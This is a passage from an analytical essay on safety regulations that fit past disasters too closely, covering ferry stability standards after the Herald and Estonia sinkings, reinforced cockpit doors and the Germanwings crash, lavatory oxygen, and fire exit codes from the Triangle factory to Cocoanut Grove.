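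IMO began work on SOLAS 90 after the *European Gateway* capsized following a collision in 1982, killing five people. The *Herald* disaster brought the standard's adoption forward, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for the Oil Pollution Act, but the standard was not designed around the *Herald*, which had no hole in its side. The door rules did come from the *Herald*, and they dealt mainly with crews forgetting to close a door or not knowing it was open.

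The management faults led to a broader measure, a code requiring every shipping company to run a safety management system. IMO made it mandatory in 1994, but passenger ships had until July 1998 to comply.

SOLAS 90 applied only to ships built after 29 April 1990. Regulators had traditionally used grandfather clauses to exempt existing ships from major design changes. Britain proposed bringing all existing ferries up to the standard between 1994 and 2004, at an estimated average cost of £650,000 a ship for its own fleet. Most governments thought this too demanding. In April 1992 they chose a slightly weaker version and phased it in over 11 years, starting with the ferries least likely to survive damage. The first deadline was 1 October 1994.

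### How the Estonia sank

The *Estonia* sank three days before that deadline, on the night of 28 September 1994, while sailing from Tallinn to Stockholm. Of the 989 people aboard, 852 died.

The ferry's bow was a visor, a hinged steel nose that swung upwards in port. The vehicle ramp behind it served as an inner door when raised. The top of the raised ramp fitted into a box-like housing inside the visor, so the visor could pull the ramp open.

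*Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA* (Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau, 2025) found that the three locks holding the visor shut had no safety margin for realistic waves. The weather that night was a typical autumn gale, with a significant wave height (the average of the highest third of the waves) of about four metres, though single waves may have been much higher. A visor built to the rules that classification societies, the private bodies that survey ships, adopted in 1982 would have needed 20 locks of the same strength, according to a 2007 analysis cited in the report. The *Estonia* entered service in 1980, and nobody applied the new rules to existing ships.

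The waves broke the locks on the Estonia's bow visor, probably shortly after 1 a.m. The visor fell, struck the underwater part of the bow and dragged the ramp fully open. Thousands of tonnes of water entered the car deck. At first it sloshed from side to side, partly held back by the casing around the stairs and lifts along the middle of the deck. Then it gathered on the starboard side, and the ship leaned over suddenly and did not recover.

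The officers probably turned the ship to port, which moved the open bow away from the waves, slowed the flooding and gave several hundred people time to reach the open deck. But the lean had put ventilation openings under water, and the sea began to fill the spaces below the car deck. It also ran down through the casing, whose sliding doors could hold back fire but not water. The ferry was on its side within about 20 to 35 minutes of the first lean. The lifeboats were as useless as the *Eastland*'s had been, because the crew could not lower them from a ship leaning so far.

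The officers on the Estonia's bridge could not see the visor from where they steered. The sensors for its indicator lamps were positioned so that the lamps did not show it had come off, and its bottom lock had no lamp. Crew in the engine control room saw on a television screen that water was coming in around the ramp. The bridge had a screen too, but it hung by the entrance to the chartroom, out of sight from the steering position. The officers received two reports of metallic noises and sent someone to investigate, but did not slow down. Nobody had told them that visors had broken on other ships.

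### The new investigation of 2020 to 2025

In September 2020 a television documentary showed a hole in the starboard side of the wreck of the Estonia, which strengthened theories that a collision or an explosion had sunk the ship. Estonia, Finland and Sweden opened a preliminary assessment to decide whether to reopen the original investigation, published in 1997. Finland and Sweden first had to change their laws to allow work at the site.

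Investigators took almost 45,000 photographs of the Estonia wreck, raised the bow ramp and interviewed 68 survivors. The damage on the starboard side was about 25 metres long and matched the shape of the bedrock on which the wreck had rested and shifted. Steel from the hull showed no sign of explosives. Computer simulations reproduced the sinking with water entering through an open bow. A hole in the side alone would not have made the ship lean so suddenly.

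Investigators concluded in a December 2025 report that bow failure sank the *Estonia* and that there was no reason to reopen the full investigation. Reuters' *Bow failure caused 1994 Estonia ferry disaster, final report shows* (2025) describes the report as an attempt to close the case for good.

The 1997 commission had called the ship seaworthy, and Roosipuu and colleagues disagreed on this important point. They accept that the crew had good reason to think it was seaworthy, but they found that the authorities should never have certified it for the route.

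SOLAS already required a second barrier at the bow. The collision bulkhead, a strong wall a short way behind the bow, had to extend above the car deck. On the *Estonia* the ramp served as this extension, but it stood about 4.5 metres too far forward. The Finnish authorities, who were responsible for the ship when it was new, had accepted this without recording an exemption. An exemption would have required the ferry to stay within 20 nautical miles of land, ruling out the crossing from Tallinn to Stockholm. Neither the Finnish authorities nor the classification society, Bureau Veritas, had checked the design of the visor's locks.

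### What the 1988 rules could have done

| Measure adopted in 1988 | Bearing on the *Estonia* |
|---|---|
| Locking the doors before sailing | None. The crew had closed the visor's bottom lock, and it broke. |
| Bridge indicators for open doors | Very little. The ship had lamps, but they did not reveal the loss of the visor. |
| Cameras or leak detectors at the doors | Relevant. A camera showed the water, but the officers could not see the screen while steering. |
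| SOLAS 90 damage stability | Relevant, but not required of a ship built in 1980. |

SOLAS 90 probably would not have saved the *Estonia*. A British research programme found the standard adequate in waves of up to 1.5 metres. Vassalos, York and colleagues (2007), in *Design implications of the new harmonised probabilistic damage stability regulations*, put the limit for ro-ros at about three metres. The waves that night were four metres high, and both figures assume a hole in the side rather than an open bow. A more stable ship might have leaned more slowly and given more people time to get out.

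The rules on locking doors and on indicators fitted the *Herald* accident too closely. They protected against a door left open, but a door that breaks at sea floods the same deck. People could have seen this gap in 1988, since the *Princess Victoria* had been lost through a broken door 35 years earlier. Bow visors on other ferries had also been damaged repeatedly. In January 1993 the bow of the *Diana II*, which had the same design as the *Estonia*'s, was damaged. Shipowners treated such damage as routine, and nobody collected the reports. A previous owner of the *Estonia* had obtained a quotation for strengthening the locks, but the new owner never heard about it.

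Weak enforcement explains more of the Estonia disaster than the narrow rules of 1988 do. The rule on the collision bulkhead was older than both accidents and applied however the outer door failed. If the authorities had enforced it, the ship would have had either its ramp or another door well behind the visor, and the loss of the visor would probably not have opened the car deck to the sea.

### The Stockholm Agreement

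After the *Estonia* sank, IMO appointed a panel of experts and told it to consider even unlikely accidents if their consequences would be unacceptable. The panel had no time to compare costs with benefits. It called water on the car deck the most dangerous problem for a ro-ro, and proposed that old and new ferries should meet SOLAS 90 with up to 50 centimetres of water on that deck.

A SOLAS conference in November 1995 unanimously extended the full SOLAS 90 standard to existing ferries, with deadlines running to 2005. The proposal on water on deck failed. Several governments said their seas were too calm to need it, and others said many ships would have to be scrapped. Britain estimated that its fleet would need £52.1 million of work to meet both SOLAS 90 and the panel's standard.

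The conference instead let groups of countries set stricter rules for ferries sailing between their own ports. Northern European governments did so in the Stockholm Agreement of 1996, which took effect in April 1997 and gave existing ferries until October 2002 to comply. IMO dates the agreement to 1993 on its web page, apparently confusing it with an earlier deal that applied SOLAS 90 to existing ferries on most routes between Britain and the Continent.

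Under the Stockholm Agreement, a designer works out how the ferry would float after a collision had holed its side, then adds water on the car deck to the calculation. The depth of water, at most half a metre, depends on how far the deck remains above the sea after the damage and on the waves expected along the route, up to a significant height of four metres. A higher deck takes on less water from the waves, so the designer must add less.

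The owner can choose a performance-based test instead. Engineers put a scale model with the worst damage into a tank with waves like those on the ferry's route. The model has to survive five runs, each equal to 30 minutes at full scale.

This rule fits the last accident much less closely than the door rules did. Scott points out in *Damage Stability of Ro-Pax Ships with Water-on-Deck* that neither the *Herald* nor the *Estonia* sank because of the kind of collision the rules assume. A third ferry, the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, later sank because of water from firefighting. Water reached the car deck in a different way each time, and a ferry that can carry some water there has a better chance of surviving in all three cases.

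But the chance may still be small. On the example deck above, half a metre of water weighs 1,000 tonnes, and several times that entered the *Estonia*, so the 1995 reforms also dealt with the bow. IMO urged governments to apply the classification societies' new strength rules for bow doors to existing ferries as well as new ones. Its safety committee also agreed that every bow door should have an inner door behind it, that the door alarms should make a sound, and that the engine room should have a screen showing leaks.

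Scott, who worked for the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency, thought the 1990s upgrades seemed to have reduced ferry casualties in European waters, though he gave no figures.

### Damage to one fifth of the breadth

SOLAS 90 and the Stockholm Agreement both assumed that a collision would penetrate the hull by no more than one fifth of the ship's breadth, which is five metres on a ferry 25 metres wide. If a designer puts a lengthwise wall just over five metres in from the side, everything behind it stays dry in the official calculation.

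Real collisions often go deeper. According to Scott, accident statistics show that about 45% of side damage has gone past the one-fifth line.

Some ferries have a long lower hold, a space for vehicles below the car deck with lengthwise walls on each side. It has few or no walls across it, so one deep hole can flood all of it. A British study of an existing ferry of this kind simulated damage to the hold, one side compartment and the car deck. In the simulation, the hold filled slowly until the edge of the car deck went under, and then water spread quickly across the deck. The ferry sank in less than 20 minutes in an almost calm sea.

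The one-fifth assumption gave designers a reason to put such holds just inside the line, beyond the reach of any damage the rules assumed. It is harder to establish whether the assumption led to more of these holds, because owners wanted the extra vehicle space anyway. The ship in the British study had also met an alternative standard from 1973, which did not rely on a fixed depth of damage.

Later events offer some support for the idea that designers place walls at the damage depth the rules assume. The 2009 rules include a separate check for minor damage, which assumes a depth of one tenth of the ship's breadth. An IMO working group soon called for research on long lower holds, especially those with walls one tenth of the breadth in from the side.

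### Adding up many possible damages

Since January 2009 SOLAS has used a probabilistic standard for new passenger ships. Instead of testing a few prescribed holes, designers consider a large number of possible ones, each with a probability taken from records of past collisions. Vassalos and colleagues set out the calculation:

A = sum of (w × p × s)

Here p is the probability that a collision floods a particular compartment or group of compartments, and s is the probability that the ship survives it. The designer repeats the calculation for three drafts, or depths at which the loaded ship may float, and w is the weight given to each. The total, A, is the attained index. It has to reach the required index, R, which rises with the ship's length and the number of people aboard.

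Suppose a ship has a single draft and three groups of possible damage. The first group has a probability of 50%, and the ship always survives it. The second has a probability of 30%, and the ship survives it four times out of five. The third has a probability of 20%, and the ship never survives it. A is then 0.5 + 0.24 + 0, or 0.74. If R is 0.70, the ship passes, even though 20% of the collisions that breach its hull are certain to sink it.

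The survival probability also comes from a formula:

s = K × [(greatest righting lever ÷ 0.12 metres) × (range ÷ 16 degrees)]^¼

The righting lever is the sideways distance between weight and buoyancy, and the range is the span of angles over which it still pulls the damaged ship upright. A lever above 0.12 metres or a range above 16 degrees does not raise the score further. For passenger ships, K is 1 if the ship settles at a lean of up to 7 degrees, and falls to 0 at 15 degrees. A ship with half the full lever and half the full range still scores 0.71 because of the fourth root.

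British and Dutch researchers drew up two new ferry designs to make the most of the 2009 rules, and the results were worrying. Studies completed in 2009 found weaknesses in small ferries and in those with long lower holds. A small ferry has a lower R to reach, so it can pass with more damages that it would not survive. At least two of the studies showed that a new ferry with a long lower hold could meet the rules and still sink quickly in a calm sea. The calculation gives such a damage a score of zero, but good scores for other damages can make up for it. The check for minor damage is meant to limit this, but Vassalos and colleagues called it arbitrary, and Scott wrote that simple, realistic damages could still capsize a ferry rapidly.

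The European Union therefore required new ferries to meet the Stockholm Agreement as well as the 2009 standard, as a temporary precaution. IMO then raised the required index for passenger ships in amendments that took effect in January 2020. The EU revised its directive in 2023 to take account of those amendments.

### Whether many damages solve the problem

A rule drawn from hundreds of collisions cannot fit a single accident too closely, as the 1988 door rules did. It gives a ship credit for surviving many kinds of hole, including some deeper than one fifth of the ship's breadth. But it still depends on past data at three points.

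Statisticians fitted the target, R, to existing ships so that new ones would be about as safe, on average, as those built to SOLAS 90. Scott reports a widespread belief that this baseline left out the extra safety from the Stockholm Agreement. If so, a ferry could meet the new rule and still be less safe than the northern European ferry it replaced.

The survival formula rests on thin evidence. Scott found that 68% of the test results behind a key analysis came from a model of one ferry, with one kind of damage to the middle of the hull. Researchers varied the model's draft and the height of its centre of gravity, but the ferry had no long lower hold. The formula also undervalues some features that help in reality. Vassalos and colleagues showed that watertight casings along the sides of the car deck barely raised a ship's score, so designers had no incentive to add them.

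The choice of accidents matters most for a ship like the *Estonia*. The 2009 formula had no separate term for water on the car deck, partly because Sigmund Rusaas argued in 2003 that the difference between ferries and other passenger ships was small enough to ignore. His reason was that about 90% of recorded collisions had happened in waves below two metres and almost none in waves above four metres.

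That is a reasonable argument about collisions, but a door that breaks at sea is most likely to break in high waves. The conditions in which the *Estonia* sank have almost no weight in collision records, and adding more collisions would not change that. The strength of bow doors and the barrier behind them therefore need rules separate from the index.

Even collisions had not severely tested the standards by 2010, when Scott wrote that he knew of no passenger ro-ro in EU waters that had suffered major damage beyond the one-fifth line.

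## Locked cockpit doors after September 2001 and the Germanwings crash

### What the attacks changed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators asked for stronger cockpit doors to keep out hijackers, as they had asked for stronger bow doors after the *Estonia* sank. In 2015, a strengthened cockpit door prevented a Germanwings captain from getting back to his controls.

In September 2001, hijackers took over four American airliners and flew three of them into buildings. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Until then, airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land somewhere and bargain. These hijackers wanted to fly the aircraft themselves, and the cockpit doors did little to stop them.

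By 17 October, according to *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2001), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was letting airlines modify their doors quickly. A team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants had advised it on the changes. Some of the changes could conflict with existing safety standards for doors, but the team considered those risks small compared with the risk of another intruder, and the FAA (2002) agreed.

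Congress then told the FAA to issue a lasting rule without first asking for public comment. That rule, *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002), required doors that could withstand forced entry, small-arms fire and fragments from explosions. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* gives the deadline as 9 April 2003 and the estimated cost as $12,000 to $17,000 a door. After the attacks, the FAA published six amendments on reinforced doors, each effective immediately, and was still answering public comments on them in 2005.

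The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, set a similar standard. From November 2003, it covered passenger aircraft that had more than 60 seats or weighed more than 45.5 tonnes. Each pilot had to be able to lock and unlock the door from their seat.

### Letting the crew in

A door that nobody can force open is dangerous if the pilots collapse behind it. American rules therefore required a way for cabin crew to get in during an emergency. On a typical airliner, a crew member outside can ask to enter, and the pilots can check a camera before unlocking the door. If nobody in the cockpit responds to an emergency request, the door unlocks after a delay. A pilot can refuse the request, and the refusal must keep the door locked, because a hijacker might have forced a crew member to make the request.

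| Who is in the cockpit | Who is outside | What should happen | What does happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy pilot | A hijacker | The door stays shut | The pilot refuses, and the door stays shut |
| An unconscious pilot | The crew | The door opens | Nobody refuses, and the door opens after a delay |
| A pilot who means to crash | The crew | The door opens | The pilot refuses, and the door stays shut |

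The lock cannot distinguish the first case from the third, because in both someone inside has refused entry. Designers had to decide whether to trust the person in the cockpit or the person outside, and they chose the person in the cockpit.

Australia's version of the rule failed more simply. In 2005 the government extended the door requirement to aircraft with 30 to 59 seats, but did not require them to have emergency access to the cockpit or a way to unlock the door from a pilot's seat. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Operational and flight safety implications* (2007) found that on some types a pilot had to leave the controls to open the door. On the Embraer Brasilia, the only flight attendant had to stay locked in the cockpit whenever a pilot was out, leaving the passengers unattended. On several other types, the cabin crew had almost no way in if both pilots collapsed.

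Airlines had raised these concerns before the Australian rule took effect. The government's transport security office wrote the rule and asked the civil aviation regulator for safety advice, but got little. The office had described the threat of a terrorist attack on regional airlines as low. Pilot incapacitation was much more familiar. The ATSB counted 43 reports of it between January 2000 and July 2005, including one that affected both pilots. Security officials later told the investigators that adding the American safety requirements would have had little effect on security. The risk the rule created was therefore largely avoidable, and it arose because one office was responsible for hijacking and another for other safety risks.

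### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour into the flight the captain left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend towards the ground, according to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

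About four minutes after the captain left, someone buzzed to be let back in. Over the next six and a half minutes, the cockpit recorder picked up calls on the intercom, knocking, a voice asking for the door to be opened and finally violent blows. The co-pilot did not respond to any of these or to the air traffic controllers. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and all 150 people aboard died.

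The 27-year-old co-pilot had interrupted his training in 2008 because of severe depression. He regained his medical certificate in July 2009 on condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned. The doctors who renewed it each year knew his history, but the certificate did not require regular assessments by a psychiatrist. In December 2014 he became ill again. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Doctors gave him several sick notes, but not all the notes reached Germanwings, and none of the doctors told the authorities about his illness.

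European rules relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. The BEA pointed out that this safeguard is weak when the illness affects a pilot's judgement, and when reporting it could end a career. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, his insurance would have paid a lump sum of about €59,000, with nothing to replace his future income. A German doctor who broke medical confidentiality risked up to a year in prison, and the law was unclear about when a danger to the public justified disclosure.

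The BEA treated the failure of this medical system as the main problem to fix, and none of its eleven recommendations concerned the door's design. But the BEA also found that the reinforced door had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

The people outside would have had more than six minutes to break down a pre-2001 door, and they might well have succeeded. It is less certain that the captain could then have saved the aircraft. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir Boeing 767 got back into the cockpit after the relief co-pilot had put the aircraft into a dive. He asked the co-pilot to help him pull up, but the co-pilot kept commanding the nose down, and 217 people died.

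### Who the door was meant to stop

The BEA concluded that the people who wrote the door rules had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit. They had allowed for a pilot falling ill, a sudden loss of pressure and a jammed door, but had not fully considered a pilot who wanted to crash the plane, even when they later refined the rules.

They had some reason to consider it. BEA searched accident records back to 1980 for events in which a crew member had deliberately endangered the flight, might have done so, or had a mental disorder that affected safety. Its list includes four passenger crashes before the 2001 attacks, in Japan, Morocco, Indonesia and the Atlantic, which killed 389 people in total. The Indonesian investigators could not establish what had happened, and nobody established why the co-pilot acted as he did in the EgyptAir crash in the Atlantic. But at least two of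 the four were clearly deliberate or the result of a captain's mental illness. The crashes also show that a pilot could destroy an airliner without a reinforced door, even with another pilot in the next seat.

Another warning came in November 2013, 16 months before the Germanwings crash. The first officer of LAM Mozambique Airlines flight 470 left the cockpit to use the toilet, and the captain then put the Embraer 190 into a fast descent while someone banged on the door. The aircraft crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard. According to *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013*, a summary of the official investigation, the airline's manual required two people in the cockpit at all times, but the crew had not followed it.

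The Namibian investigators asked ICAO to set up a working group on threats from both sides of the cockpit door, and to write standards that would stop people from locking authorised crew out. They were right to ask for this, but the request came too late. FlightGlobal reported that the Namibian government approved the release of the final report only in April 2016, three weeks after BEA published its own.

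The basic facts had been public for longer. Philip Baum, editor of an aviation security journal, told The Independent after the Germanwings crash that people might have discounted two earlier cases because both involved African airlines. One was the LAM crash, and the other was a hijacking in February 2014. An Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot used the cockpit door, which was meant to keep hijackers out, to lock out his captain, then flew to Geneva and asked for asylum.

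### The two-person recommendation

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. The attendant could open the door, and BEA thought that having someone nearby might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's thinking.

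The FAA's 2002 rules had already listed a second crew member in the cockpit as one acceptable way to deal with a pilot's collapse, and many airlines outside Europe did this. But the measure was new to much of Europe, and it was introduced there before investigators had finished their first report. In *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the measure was not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. BEA also warned that bringing another person into the cockpit could create new security risks. In Germany, a government task force concluded that the measure increased safety, but the pilots' and flight attendants' unions on the task force suggested abolishing it.

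An EASA task force found no reported incidents caused by cabin crew in the cockpit, and in July 2015 it recommended keeping the measure and reviewing it after a year. In July 2016, after surveying the industry, EASA (2016) replaced the recommendation with a weaker one, under which each airline would assess the risks itself and decide whether to keep the measure.

EASA reversed its position again on 18 May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores two people in the cockpit as the preferred policy, but only as a recommendation. It sets out who may serve as the second person and what training they need. Only qualified pilots may sit in a pilot's seat, and the senior flight attendant should stay in the cabin. National authorities can still accept an airline's alternative if the airline documents an equivalent level of safety.

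EASA also puts more weight than it did in 2015 on the risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated while alone. In one of its examples, a Lufthansa flight in 2024, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and nobody was in control of the aircraft for about ten minutes. EASA also says that experience in the United States, China, Japan and elsewhere has not revealed new risks large enough to outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

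Europe adopted the measure in haste against one rare mechanism, and it turned out to help with a more common one. The pilots' complaint about the missing risk assessment was fair, but later evidence favoured the measure. It still guarantees little against a determined pilot, as the EgyptAir crash showed, and the LAM crew had such a rule but did not follow it.

Meanwhile, American lawmakers were still working on the threat from the cabin. A reinforced door has to open when a pilot needs the toilet, so in 2018 Congress required new airliners to have a second barrier to protect the cockpit while the door is open. The FAA wrote the detailed rule in 2023, for aircraft built from August 2025, and later gave airlines until the end of July 2026 to comply. Like the 1990 ferry standard, the rule exempts existing craft. BEA examined one airline's version, a panel that closes off the area around the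 cockpit door and the toilet, and concluded that it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash.

Moving the reinforced door behind the front toilet would deal with both dangers, since a pilot could use the toilet without leaving the protected area. BEA considered this design but noted that it would take a toilet away from passengers and add cost with little or no gain in security. It also rejected fingerprint locks and keys carried by the pilots, because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the more serious threat.

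### Whether the doors have saved more people than they have killed

Nobody can count the hijackings that reinforced doors have prevented. Hijacking was far more common around 1970 and fell sharply after American airports began screening all passengers in 1973, so the doors did not cause the whole decline. Passengers have also become more likely to resist. On the fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September, passengers fought back after learning of the other attacks by telephone, and later hijackers could expect the same.

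In *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 for each life saved. They estimated that armed air marshals cost $180 million for each life saved. Of the two measures, only the doors were good value by the usual standards of American regulation.

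Their figure implies that the doors save 50 lives a year, an estimate that depends heavily on how likely another attack would have been without them. The figure also predates the crashes in Namibia and the Alps, which killed 183 people, or about eight a year since the American deadline of 2003. Subtracting all eight from the 50 raises the cost to about $950,000 per life saved, which is still low.

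A break-even estimate doesn't require guessing how many attacks there would have been without the doors. The 183 deaths are about 6% of the toll of September 2001, so the doors have saved more people than they have killed if the probability that they prevented an attack on that scale is more than about one in sixteen. This threshold is on the high side because it assumes that the locked-out pilots would otherwise have saved both aircraft. But it leaves out Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard and whose loss remains unexplained. If a locked door caused those deaths too, the threshold rises to about one in seven.

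The door rule fits the definition of an overfitted rule because it protected against the attack of 2001 but increased the risk of losing an aircraft in another way. It was probably still worth having. The avoidable mistakes were smaller. Australia left out emergency access, and Europe took more than a decade to recommend a second person in the cockpit.

### Oxygen in the lavatories

In early 2011 the FAA ordered airlines to disable the oxygen generators in the lavatories of about 6,000 American airliners because it feared that a passenger could tamper with one behind a locked door. The airlines did the work before the FAA made the order public in March.

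The order left anyone in a lavatory without an oxygen mask if the cabin lost pressure. At cruising altitude, a person may have less than a minute of useful consciousness in which to get out and find a mask elsewhere. The FAA knew this and accepted the risk, as it had accepted the safety risks of the first reinforced doors in 2001.

This time the FAA soon looked for a way to deal with both dangers. It asked a committee of experts for a safer design, and in 2012 it ordered airlines to restore oxygen to lavatories using equipment that met the security concern. Airlines had about three years to comply, so some lavatories could be without oxygen for around four years in all.

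## Fire exit codes from the Triangle factory to nightclub fires

### A code for each kind of building

In 1911, 146 people died in a fire at the Triangle clothing factory in New York. A locked door contributed to the deaths, although state law already banned locking it.

American fire codes grew one kind of building at a time, usually after a fire in one. People remained unprotected in kinds of buildings the codes didn't yet cover, in older buildings that were exempt, and where enforcement was weak.

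| Fire | How people died | Rules that followed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iroquois Theatre, Chicago, 1903 (about 600 dead) | Stage curtains burned, and the crowd pressed against doors that opened inwards | Outward-opening doors, lit exit signs and fire-resistant curtains | Most buildings other than theatres |
| Triangle factory, New York, 1911 (146 dead) | A door was locked, the fire escape collapsed and ladders were too short | Worker numbers tied to exits, fire drills, sprinklers in some tall factories | Places of entertainment, and lower factories from the sprinkler rule |
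| Cocoanut Grove, Boston, 1942 (492 dead) | Decorations burned and a revolving door jammed | Hinged doors beside revolving doors, stricter rules for nightclubs | Sprinklers in many existing clubs |
| Our Lady of the Angels school, Chicago, 1958 (95 dead) | Smoke rose through an open stairwell | Sprinklers, enclosed stairs and better alarms in schools, including old ones | Other kinds of building |
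| The Station, Rhode Island, 2003 (100 dead) | Stage fireworks lit foam, and the crowd blocked the exits | Sprinklers in new nightclubs and in existing ones for more than 100 people | Smaller existing clubs |

The details of the Iroquois fire come from *A History Written in Disaster*, an unsigned online history. Experts soon saw that the fire's lessons applied beyond theatres. Schulte (2013), in *Fire Protection History-Part 153*, reprints a May 1911 report by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes American fire standards. The NFPA pointed out that the Iroquois and the Triangle factory were both "fireproof" buildings. Such a building can survive a fire, but hundreds of people inside can die if they have too few exits and no way to put out a small fire.

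### The Triangle fire

The Triangle Waist Company employed about 600 people on the top three floors of the ten-storey Asch Building. On 25 March 1911, a fire broke out on the eighth floor. The fire marshal suspected that someone had dropped a match or cigarette among oil cans and fabric scraps (Murray, 2023, *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*).

Most of the dead worked on the ninth floor, where the door to one of the two staircases was locked. *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire Trial* recounts that a few people climbed down the outside fire escape before it collapsed. The fire department's ladders reached only the seventh floor.

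The state's Labor Law required factory doors to open outwards where practicable and banned locking them during working hours. The fine for a first conviction was $50, so prosecutors charged the owners with manslaughter instead. Detectives had found a charred piece of the door with its bolt sticking out, but the jury acquitted both men. One juror, quoted in *Triangle Shirtwaist Fire Trial*, believed the door had been locked but was not convinced the owners knew.

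The locked door was therefore a failure of enforcement, but even a sound fire escape would have been a poor way out. NFPA's committee considered iron fire escapes unfit for tall buildings because people had to climb down past windows that might be full of flames. It preferred enclosed brick stair towers, but warned that relying on exits alone was like fighting an epidemic by providing good trains out of town.

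### The Factory Investigating Commission

In June 1911 the New York legislature created a Factory Investigating Commission to study factory conditions well beyond the Triangle fire, including fire hazards, ventilation, disease and the quality of inspection. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, a fire in the state capitol a few days after the Triangle disaster had made legislators more receptive. The Commission's chairman and vice-chairman were both powerful legislators, which helped its proposals become law.

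The Commission's staff investigated 3,385 workplaces, and its members heard 472 witnesses at 59 public hearings. Its chief counsel, Abram Elkus, thought the most important problem, ahead of fire, was unsanitary factories and industrial disease, which killed thousands of people with little publicity. Investigators found that only 41 of 359 chemical plants had fans to remove poisonous gas and dust. The resulting laws dealt with ventilation, machine guards, lifts, bakeries and foundries as well as fire. The state also began to register factories, because inspectors often did not know where the factories were.

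In effect, the Commission used the attention that followed the Triangle fire to look for other dangers. Employers called the new laws costly and impractical, and in 1915 their allies in the legislature passed several bills to weaken them. The governor vetoed all but one.

The *Preliminary Report of the Factory Investigating Commission* (1912) called the Asch Building, which housed the Triangle factory, much better than hundreds of others. Many small factories occupied converted tenements with wooden stairs two or three feet wide. The only limit on crowding was a requirement for 250 cubic feet of air per worker, which meant 25 square feet of floor each under a ten-foot ceiling but less than 17 under a fifteen-foot ceiling. Like the old lifeboat rule based on tonnage, this rule was based on volume and did not account for whether everyone could get out.

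A 1913 state law, summarised in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (2012), allowed 14 people on a floor for every 22 inches of stair width in new buildings, or every 18 inches in existing ones. Triangle had an average of 200 people on each of its floors in the Asch Building. The building's two staircases were each 33 inches wide, so the law would have allowed at most about 50 people a floor, leaving aside extra allowances for sprinklers and enclosed hallways.

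The Commission's inquiry was very broad, but its sprinkler proposal closely fitted the Triangle fire. New York's fire chief testified that sprinklers would probably have saved everyone at Triangle. The Commission did not want to recommend anything drastic, however, and proposed them only for factories that were over seven storeys or 90 feet high, had wooden floors or trim, and employed more than 200 people above the seventh floor. It set the height limit because ladders could not reach higher floors. The proposal covered the Asch Building, which had housed the Triangle factory, but not a six-storey factory with wooden stairs.

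The Commission decided against requiring automatic alarms to warn workers because it thought panic after a false alarm was the greater danger. Instead, it proposed a fire drill every three months in factories with more than 25 people above the ground floor.

For many other hazards, it thought the remedy was to enforce existing law. Six city departments and the state Department of Labor had shared responsibility for fire safety in New York's factories. If an owner moved a box from the fire escape to the passage leading to it, jurisdiction passed from the police to the Department of Labor. A new city fire law gave most of these powers to the fire department.

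### From factory exits to the Life Safety Code

NFPA credits the Triangle fire with leading to its Building Exits Code, but the Committee on Safety to Life, which it appointed in 1913, drew on more than one disaster. The committee's first report listed seven fires that had together killed over 1,000 people. They included fires in a theatre, a school, factories and a lodging house, and the committee found inadequate exits in every type of construction.

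The NFPA committee wrote its detailed rules for one kind of building at a time. It completed codes for factories in 1918, department stores in 1921 and schools in 1922. The first Building Exits Code followed in 1927. NFPA later renamed it the Life Safety Code, and federal workplace regulators took their exit rules from the 1970 edition, according to NOAA's *Means of Egress*. Apart from those federal rules, the code binds owners only where a state or city adopts it.

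The school code, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 180* (2013), required that everyone be able to leave within three minutes. The committee assumed that 45 people a minute could pass through each 22 inches of stair width, or 135 in three minutes. For 450 pupils on the upper floors, that meant 3.3 widths, which the code rounded up to four, or two staircases of two widths each. It then added a third staircase in case fire or smoke blocked any one of them.

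### Cocoanut Grove

The committee's 1922 plan grouped restaurants with hotels and apartment houses rather than with theatres and other places of public assembly. Boston's rules had a similar gap twenty years later. The city had no official category for nightclubs, so the Cocoanut Grove counted as a restaurant, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Cocoanut Grove Fire*.

The Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston occupied a converted garage and warehouse, with bamboo and rattan on the walls and satin on the ceilings. On 28 November 1942, fire spread from an artificial palm tree to the ceiling of the basement lounge. A busboy had lit a match beside the tree, but the official cause remained undetermined. People rushing to leave jammed the revolving door at the main entrance.

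The restaurant category was too narrow, because a crowded nightclub needs exits much as a theatre does. But enforcement may have mattered as much. A fire lieutenant, Frank Linney, had inspected the club eight days before the fire. Prosecutors later charged him with neglecting his duty, saying he had missed the lack of fire doors and the bolts that made emergency exits unusable. A court acquitted him. If the prosecutors were right about the bolts, the club had the same defect as the Triangle factory, and putting it in a better category would not have fixed that.

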